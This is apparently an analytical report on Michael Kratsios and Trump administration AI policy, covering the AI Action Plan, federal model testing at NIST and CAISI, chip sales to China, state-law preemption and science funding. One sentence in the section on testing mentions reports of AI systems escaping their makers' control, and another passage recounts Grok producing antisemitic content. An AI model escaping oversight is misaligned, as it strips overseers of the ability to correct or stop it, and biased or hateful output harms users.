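The plan also goes further than Kratsios's testimony did on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, is to lead a program on interpretability, methods for controlling AI systems, and ways to make them resist inputs designed to make them fail. Kratsios had talked to senators about measuring models, which can show that a model behaves badly but not why. The White House justified the program by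 admitting that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," which makes the systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defense.

That argument is about military usefulness, but people who fear losing control of AI want much the same research. Ball's interests may help explain why the plan includes the program. In November 2024, before he joined OSTP, he published proposals for how the Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. Kratsios was more guarded at CSIS, where he said the government should evaluate the gravest risks but that they must not become "the dominant driving force" of its AI policy, as he believed they had under Biden.

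### The risk framework and bias

The plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. This gives Cruz much of what he wanted, but it does nothing to improve the measurement of models, so it departs from Kratsios's testimony that NIST should keep to measurement science.

The administration also proposed that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias." This would turn the complaint about bias from the January order's preamble into a condition for federal contracts. But objectivity in a model is difficult to measure, and the plan includes no test for it.

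Edward Markey had particular reason to be disappointed, since Kratsios had referred him to the plan on face recognition tests and on companies' checks for discrimination. The plan does not require such checks, and it mentions facial recognition only in a complaint about Chinese companies' influence on international standards. Agencies could still use NIST's guidelines to test whether their own systems comply with existing law, including laws against discrimination.

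### Chips and exports

The section on export controls follows from Kratsios's "promote and protect" strategy and his call for better enforcement. Under the plan, the Commerce Department is to work with intelligence agencies to find smuggled chips and increase checks on buyers in high-risk countries. Officials are also to explore using location features on advanced chips to confirm that the chips have not reached "countries of concern."

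Some of the plan's proposals were tougher than anything Kratsios had described. The United States already restricted exports of major chipmaking machines, and the administration now wanted controls on many of their components. It also wanted allies to adopt similar rules and was prepared to use tariffs against those that supplied goods the United States restricted.

The plan does not specify which chips China may buy. Ball told Statecraft that this was deliberate, since the Commerce Department writes those rules. Shortly before Kratsios spoke at CSIS, the administration had decided to let Nvidia apply for licenses to sell China its H20, a chip less powerful than its best. Kratsios said that the highest-end chips must stay out of China and that enforcement was "really key." But he thought that the physical diversion of chips probably got too much attention, since the racks that hold them weigh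 tons and inspectors can count them. His interviewer had just cited a *Financial Times* report of more than $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips that year. If that figure is roughly right, the weight of the racks has not done much to prevent smuggling.

The export program is the part of the plan most clearly traceable to Kratsios. Companies would offer other countries complete packages of chips, models and applications, and federal agencies would help arrange the deals. He had promised something similar in his written answers to Dan Sullivan. At CSIS, he said the idea came from his first term, when he struggled to persuade foreign ministers to replace Huawei's equipment because the United States had no attractive package to offer.

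### State AI laws

The plan's provisions on state AI laws go beyond Kratsios's testimony, since senators had not asked him about the subject. Under the plan, OMB is to work with agencies that run AI-related funding programs so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit its funding if its rules may make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission is to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its own powers. The plan also states that it is not meant to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it does not define the word, which gives officials a good deal of discretion.

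Congress had just dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Trump called for a single national standard when he launched the plan. Kratsios described the plan's own measures as "pretty niche" and said that the real solution required Congress. Ball made a similar distinction, telling Frazier and Rozenshtein that the funding provision was aimed mainly at the most heavily regulatory state bills and had nothing to do with laws against deepfakes, for example. That limit was his reading as the drafter and is not in the plan's text.

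### How people judged the plan

The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, welcomed the plan as a pro-innovation way to beat China. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, did not vote for Trump but thought the plan might be the administration's best-received policy on any subject. He approved of its work on evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability, and noted that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had endorsed it on the show.

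Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also supported the research on interpretability and control and saw bipartisan consensus in many of the provisions. It warned that the limits on state funding and the demand for "objective" models could undo some of that agreement. Republicans who value states' independence might object to the funding limits, and Democrats worried about misinformation and bias might object to the demand for objectivity.

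*White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reported that other critics thought the plan did a big favor to the largest technology companies. The industry backgrounds of Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios lend this view some support. So does the plan's text, under which the Federal Trade Commission is to review investigations begun under Biden and seek to change past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation."

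But the industry did not get everything it wanted. The plan does not address copyright, and the chip location checks could burden manufacturers. Kratsios argued that deregulation mainly helps small firms because start-ups, unlike giant companies, cannot afford lawyers to deal with conflicting state laws. Ball scorned the idea that companies could earn preemption and protection from lawsuits just by publishing documents about their models' safety. Both replies are partly convincing, though neither explains why companies under investigation should benefit from the review.

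The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) records that the committee's Democrats were divided when Kratsios returned in September. Cantwell thanked him for including technical standards and exports. Baldwin told him that talk of American AI meant nothing while the administration was "cutting the legs out from under our researchers," and cited more than $800 million in cancelled National Science Foundation grants.

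### What became of the team

Ball left first, in August 2025, to return to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He said he had no disagreement with the administration but was better at developing ideas than at making agencies carry them out. OSTP remained responsible for getting agencies to carry out the plan. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) called Kratsios as its only witness at a hearing on the plan.

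Sacks and Krishnan left their posts in 2026. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). Clayton was also to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI.

Kratsios stayed longer than the others. The Revolving Door Project's profile *Dean Ball*, written after Sacks and Krishnan had left, describes Kratsios as still running OSTP. It also lists him and Sacks as co-chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Sacks therefore kept an advisory role, while Clayton took on a coordinating job that overlaps with the one Kratsios had told the Senate was OSTP's.

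## How the disputes from the hearing have turned out

Kratsios returned to the Senate on 10 September 2025 to testify before a Commerce subcommittee, where many of the same senators repeated their complaints. Hendrix (2025) published the transcript in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*. The AI Action Plan was already out, so Kratsios could no longer defer questions until its release. He instead referred many of them to other agencies, often correctly. The president, Congress and the Commerce Department have made most of the decisions on testing, research money, chips and state laws.

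### Testing models without binding rules

Kratsios's view of testing has hardly changed. When John Hickenlooper asked how advanced the evaluation of AI models was, Kratsios said "certainly not advanced enough" and called the underlying measurement science his "number one priority" for NIST. He wanted NIST to work on how to test rather than what to test for, so that agencies and companies could run whatever tests they needed by a sound method. Hickenlooper also wanted outside evaluators, so that companies would not grade "their own homework," but the bill he described would have NIST publish only voluntary guidelines for those evaluators.

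Kratsios has been blunter abroad. He told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, and he repeated the point at the AI summit in India in February 2026. But he does want American standards to spread. He told Todd Young that China had proposed a global AI body in Shanghai just after the AI Action Plan came out, and that this made American leadership on model evaluation more urgent. His argument depends on the United States having a testing body that other countries respect.

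The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It made a reasonable start that September, publishing a comparison that found DeepSeek's models weaker than American ones in performance and security.

Collin Burns left the center in April 2026, within days of becoming its director. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became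 acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

NIST itself kept working on measurement. A week after Fall resigned, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation platform. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), the platform grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, which is close to what Kratsios had asked for. But the center had stopped publishing its own safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Even OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money.

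The administration found that it could stop a model without a new law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's AI website, lists as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security." The title marks a change from his January 2025 order, which was about removing barriers. Later in June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive that in effect made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's security plans. Сизов calls the directive unclear, which is the main objection to governing this way, because without a published requirement to follow, a company can only guess at what will satisfy an official.

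The episode weakens the argument that binding rules must wait for better measurement. In June, the government compelled a company to act while the science was still immature, with less warning than a rule would have given.

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump went back to persuasion and asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) wrote that the administration's usual defense had been that the companies could police themselves, and doubted that a new adviser would change much. Some in the industry want more structure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July for an independent standards body modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

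The government has one rule with penalties, Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI," which covers models that agencies buy. Three Democrats used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to test how evenly Kratsios would apply the order. Gary Peters and Jacky Rosen said Grok had produced antisemitic content, and Rosen cited a *Wired* report that the White House had pressed for Grok's approval. Edward Markey quoted a post in which Grok wrote that xAI had "tried to train me to appeal to the right." Kratsios agreed that antisemitic output was not truthful or accurate and so fell under the order. He would not say whether xAI should lose contracts. His reason, which was fair at the time, was that the White House budget office had not finished its guidance.

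Kratsios now has more responsibility for testing than he had when he gave those answers. In October 2026 the administration planned to have three senior officials from the center report to him and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center. By October the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

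Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury inconvenient findings. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the critics have the stronger case while the center is not publishing, because outsiders cannot compare its scientists' findings with what the White House does.

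The lines of authority are still changing. The new coordinating group has no statutory authority, and Kratsios is not one of its four leaders, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, who heads the group, is also due to run the White House cyber office temporarily while the nominee for Cairncross's old post awaits a Senate vote, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. If the center starts publishing again, and companies delay or repair models that do badly in its tests, Kratsios's voluntary approach will look much better. If a company released a model after a bad result and faced no consequences, that would show why Rosen had asked him about minimum requirements.

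### Leading in science on a smaller budget

Tammy Baldwin had asked Kratsios to rule out cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 66 percent. Three months later the president asked Congress for a cut of about 57 percent, from roughly $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead gave the agency $8.75 billion in January 2026, about 3 percent less than before, so the effect of a cut that large on US leadership in science remains untested.

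Research was still harmed. An agency can cancel grants it has already awarded, whatever Congress appropriates for the next year. Baldwin told Kratsios in September 2025 that the administration had canceled $8.9 billion in grants from the National Institutes of Health, in addition to those at the NSF. After a federal judge ruled against the government's instructions to fire probationary employees, the NSF took back most of those it had dismissed in February 2025. Lisa Blunt Rochester still warned Kratsios about the loss of expertise, and Rosen told him that the government could not rebuild a workforce while eliminating the agencies that were supposed to help.

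Kratsios set none of these budgets, but he has defended the thinking behind them. In a May 2025 speech to the National Academy of Sciences, he argued that discovery had slowed even as research spending grew, and that how well the money was spent mattered more than the amount. Economists have found some support for the first claim, since several fields need more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. But that may be because the easier discoveries have already been made, in which case a smaller budget would just lead to fewer of the hard ones.

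OSTP set out his alternative in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report it released in July 2026, the evening before he testified to the House Science Committee. According to Hunt (2026), in *Kratsios Drives Trump Administration Ai Research Funding Shift in 3 Ways*, the report proposes that agencies put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions," fund new kinds of research organization, and organize their work around problems that cross academic disciplines. It also proposes awarding some grants quickly, making others last much longer, and giving reviewers ways to back radically unconventional ideas. Hunt notes that the report does not specify which agencies or funding streams would change.

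Keith Cowing, who edits the website NASA Watch, found it odd to promise a golden age while "the Administration is gutting science." His complaint is about the budget, and most of the report's ideas don't require cutting it. Faster grants, for example, would help scientists at any level of funding. If the reforms made each dollar more productive, that would normally be a reason to spend more. Sudden cancellations also give universities and agencies little chance to choose what to change, even if, as a defender of the cuts could argue, they only change when money is short.

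Kratsios also argues that AI will speed up research itself. He told Young that a scientist could send an experiment to an automated laboratory and let an AI system choose the next version to run, and that the NSF was already pressing ahead with such laboratories. In November 2025 Trump ordered a larger effort of this kind at the Department of Energy, the Genesis Mission, and gave the science adviser general leadership of it. These are serious projects that are publicly funded and rely on people trained in physics, chemistry and biology as well as computing.

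In September Maria Cantwell asked Kratsios about a proposal from inside the administration. She had heard that morning that Lutnick wanted the government to take half the revenue from start-ups that grew out of university research. Kratsios said he did not know about the remark and described OSTP as "a fierce advocate for basic R&D" at universities. If so, most of that advocacy has been in private, and its results are hard to see in the president's budget request for the NSF.

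The effect on discoveries will take many years to appear, and even then people will disagree about the cause. The number of new doctoral students, the success rate of grant applications and departures of established scientists will show sooner whether the country is losing research capacity.

### Selling chips to China

In February 2025 Kratsios described protecting American technology mainly as enforcing the rules. Since then, the larger question has been what the rules should allow. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits, and sales stopped. The administration relented in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

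Trump went further that December, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, though a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to match, so that it would consider applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

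Kratsios had no authority to make any of these decisions. Shortly after the reversal on the H20, he had said that the highest-end chips must stay out of China. The H200 decision fits that statement if "highest-end" means Nvidia's newest generation, but it fits poorly if the point was to deny China chips good enough to train leading models, since American companies had trained such models on H200s and weaker chips.

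The case for selling came mostly from David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which would use the revenue to improve its own chips, and that Chinese programmers would stop writing software for American chips. Kratsios made a related argument about other countries to Ted Budd, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the September hearing. He said that if American technology did not become the standard, developers abroad would build their applications on "adversary models running on adversary chips." He therefore wanted the United States to establish itself in those markets before China had enough chips to export, and cited the deals Trump had struck in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as an example.

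This is a good argument for selling chips to the Gulf but a weaker one for selling them to China. A Gulf government that buys American chips has less need for Huawei's. China's government wants its own industry to replace Nvidia whatever Washington does, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying even the H20. It could let them use American chips until Huawei catches up, then cut off imports.

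John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, objected to the July reversal because the H20 would help Chinese companies run advanced models. Opponents of the sales also argue that computing power is the resource China most lacks, and that each shipment eases the shortage. The government's quarter share of the revenue does not answer these objections, because it does not reduce any risk the chips pose to national security.

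Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that in June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months. He was warning against overregulation, but his estimate is also relevant to chip controls, because a large supply of good chips could make a real difference when the lead is so short. Someone on Sacks's side could reply that years of controls had not produced a longer lead.

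The Commerce Department can see how many chips it licenses and who buys them. If Chinese developers used H200s to train their best models while Huawei's production grew just as fast, the case for selling would be much weaker. If Huawei lost customers and slowed its investment, Sacks and Huang would have been right about their main argument.

### One federal standard or many state laws

In September Ted Cruz asked Kratsios whether the administration supported preempting state AI laws such as California's and Colorado's, a question no senator had asked at his confirmation hearing. Kratsios called a patchwork of state rules "anti-innovation" and repeated that it favored large companies. Cruz then attacked Colorado's law for treating unequal outcomes between groups as evidence of discrimination. Kratsios called the law a very good example of why preemption was needed and said his office wanted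 to work with Congress on it.

Cruz was also introducing the SANDBOX Act, which would let a company ask for a waiver or modification of a federal regulation that obstructed its AI product. The government could grant the request for two years, under a written agreement that made the company responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. OSTP would run the program. Kratsios supported the bill's principles and said he was "very excited" to work on making the approach law. He compared it to a drone program from Trump's first term, which he said had produced the data regulators needed to write a rule on flights beyond the operator's sight.

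Cantwell asked whether Kratsios meant tests of specific uses or somebody "waiving a wand every day saying no and yes." He said those decisions would stay with the agencies. Blunt Rochester, whose state of Delaware had just started an AI sandbox, was not sure that the country needed a federal one or that OSTP should run it. Her doubt about OSTP is reasonable, because the office is small and has little experience judging whether a medical device or a loan program is safe, though it could coordinate agencies that have more.

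Peters asked who would decide which state laws were "prudent" enough to be exempt from the funding limits in the AI Action Plan, and Kratsios said the agencies would. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose money over its laws against AI-generated sexual exploitation. Kratsios answered that he had no control over agencies' budgets. That was true, but he could have said that the White House did not consider such laws burdensome. Dean Ball had already said this about laws on deepfakes.

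Some Republicans had doubts too. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told Kratsios that states had stepped in to protect the work of musicians and other artists because Congress had proved incapable of doing so. She had also spent 13 years trying to pass a federal privacy law.

Hickenlooper listed possible parts of a national AI law, including risk assessments, disclosure to users and privacy protections. Kratsios replied that he had long opposed a single sweeping law, citing the European Union as a warning. He preferred separate rules for each use and sector, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. That approach may leave gaps if state laws are preempted, because a state law on frontier models or hiring software may cover something that no federal agency regulates. Without the state law, only general laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination would remain, if any applied.

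Trump acted without Congress on 11 December 2025. His order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI," directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed Kratsios and Sacks to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone those on child safety and some other subjects. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026, favoring existing regulators over a new federal AI agency, much as Kratsios had in September.

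An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade judges that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and the second argument is difficult because there are few federal AI statutes. Only Congress can replace the differing state laws with a single national standard.

The most detailed attempt so far is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and, in exchange, require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs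 into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft bill would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. That goes well beyond anything Kratsios has asked for, and it would create a binding national rule on testing in exchange for preempting state laws. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

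Obernolte and Trahan had published the text to gather comments before formally introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Kratsios can help write a compromise, but passing it depends on whether Republicans will accept federal duties for developers and Democrats will give up state protections in exchange.
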